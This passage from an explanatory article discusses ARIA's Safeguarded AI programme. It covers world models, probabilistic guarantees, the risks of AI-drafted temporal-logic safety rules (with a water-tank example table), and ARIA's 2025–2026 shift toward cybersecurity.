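ARIA's first thesis requires teams of humans to audit the world models, because every proof depends on those models. ARIA also aims to let models from different fields work together. For instance, an epidemic model could predict a lockdown, which would change the demand in a model of the power grid. Operations researchers check their models too, but they usually build each one for a single planning problem.

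The thesis also aims to combine two kinds of uncertainty. Rain may have known statistics, while a worn pump may deliver anything from 80 to 100 percent of its rated power with no known probabilities. A combined guarantee would limit the probability of an overflow for every possible amount of wear. Operations researchers already study such problems under the name distributionally robust optimisation, so the new part would be a common language for many types of model.

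Uncertainty about the model also weakens the guarantee as the number of steps grows. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that provably obeys the rule in the model will obey it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 97.5 percent for 25 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. The bound depends on the model's accuracy, so a better model can raise it but better proofs cannot.

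Building such models takes a lot of human work. According to ARIA, the company HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain professionals, then built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising applications. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer discuss messy data and knowledge that nobody has written down, which are problems that no choice of logic removes.

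Keeping the rules separate from the model has clearer benefits. A regulator could write a rule once and apply it to models from several companies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, in which some rules take priority over others and each can use whatever formalism suits it, such as temporal logic, a cost function or a limit on a probability. Separating rules from the model is less common in operations research, where modelers often write the rules directly into the planning model, but it has been normal in formal methods since Pnueli's work in the 1970s.

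### Drafting rules from plain language

The proponents expect AI to do much of the modelling. In its first thesis, ARIA planned to train language models to extract data from spreadsheets and drawings, turn scientific papers into mathematical models, and discuss the results with human experts. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. If this worked well, far more people could use formal methods.

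The proponents' evidence is mostly indirect. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that early systems for translating mathematics into formal statements existed but were not yet good enough for their purpose. ARIA's thesis of May 2026 cites fast progress in AI generally. One of its examples is Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

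That result is weak evidence about drafting safety rules, because anyone can check an AI's rewrite of an existing program by comparing its outputs with the original's, but a new safety rule can only be compared with what people meant. On this evidence, the claim is a forecast, since neither ARIA's thesis nor its account of the change of plan reports how often language models turn a plain sentence into the right temporal-logic formula or optimisation model, or which mistakes they make.

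Accuracy would also be hard to measure well. Comparing the text of two formulas is unreliable, because formulas that look different can be equivalent and a one-symbol difference can change the meaning. A better test is whether the same trajectories satisfy both formulas. Checking only whether the solver finds the expected plan can miss mistakes.

Suppose a user writes, "Whenever the level drops below 1 metre, it must be back at 2 metres within 3 steps." The tank starts at 2 metres, and customers take 1 metre of water in each of the first two steps. The plan has 10 steps and should use as little pumping as possible. The table shows the correct formula and four plausible mistakes.

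| Formula | Mistake | Plan with the least pumping |
|---|---|---|
| G[0,7] (x < 1 → F[0,3] x ≥ 2) | none | pumps 1 metre, so the level never drops below 1 |
| F[0,7] (x < 1 → F[0,3] x ≥ 2) | "eventually" instead of "always" | pumps nothing, and the tank is empty from step 2 |
| (G[0,7] x < 1) → F[0,3] x ≥ 2 | misplaced bracket | pumps nothing, and the tank is empty from step 2 |
| G[0,7] (x < 1 ∧ F[0,3] x ≥ 2) | "and" instead of "if … then" | none exists |
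| G[0,7] (x < 1 → F[3,3] x ≥ 2) | "after exactly 3 steps" instead of "within 3 steps" | the same as with the correct formula |

The user would probably notice that no plan exists and look for the error. The two formulas that are too weak are more dangerous because the solver returns a plan without any warning. Minimising the pumping makes this worse, since the solver will use any gap in the rule that saves water. A certificate would not help, because the plan is optimal for the formula in the program. The last formula is too strict, which does not show here but could rule out good plans under other conditions.

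Solvers can help find such mistakes by searching for a trajectory that satisfies one draft and violates the other. For the first two formulas in the table, the solver could return the levels 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The user then only has to say whether an empty tank is acceptable, which is much easier than reading the formulas. If the solver proves that no such trajectory exists, the drafts are equivalent for that model and horizon, but they may still share a mistake, especially if the same language model wrote both.

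A successful proof is weaker evidence that a translation is right. For mathematics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating a translated statement as correct if an automated prover can prove it and it helps to prove other statements, as the original does. This makes sense for known theorems, because a faithful translation of a true theorem should be provable. But the safety formulas that are easiest to prove are often too weak. The rule with the misplaced bracket holds in every trajectory that starts at 2 metres, so an automated prover would prove it immediately.

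Mistakes in a model are easier to detect than mistakes in a rule. If an AI leaves the customers' water use out of a model, measurements will soon differ from the model's predictions, but no measurement can show that a rule differs from what its author meant. People also make mistakes when writing rules, as in the published recovery rules that are weaker than their descriptions, so an AI system could be useful without being perfect. ARIA expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. It is funding tools that help people review them by showing edge cases and counterexamples.

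### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA's original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning part would have trained AI systems to write models, search for proofs and produce verifiable controllers. In the applications part, two to four full teams would each have used the results in a different field. The programme aimed to show, in at least one narrow field, that AI with safety guarantees can perform better and more robustly than existing operations.

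ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced the end of the programme's machine-learning part. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's funding. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would qualify for the main grant. ARIA moved the £18 million for the machine-learning work to the mathematical tools.

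ARIA also dropped the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than general-purpose chat access, but its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false. In the thesis of May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely.

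ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. In September 2026, it opened another call, for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses.

The original applications part had nine research teams, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). These first-phase projects, which include the energy projects described above, will run to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. The ARIA thesis of May 2026 still lists energy and supply chains as later applications. But the programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications that year. The programme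 may therefore end without a full comparison between guaranteed-safe AI and the optimisation methods that grid operators already use.

Cybersecurity also calls for different specifications. Some are plain safety rules, like requiring that a firewall never forward an unauthorised message. Requiring that a program not leak a password is a hyperproperty, because it means that changing the password must not change anything an attacker can observe. Such rules usually don't need physical dynamics or probabilities. Software also has far more yes-or-no logic than continuous quantities, so SMT solvers and proof assistants suit these rules better than mixed-integer programs do.
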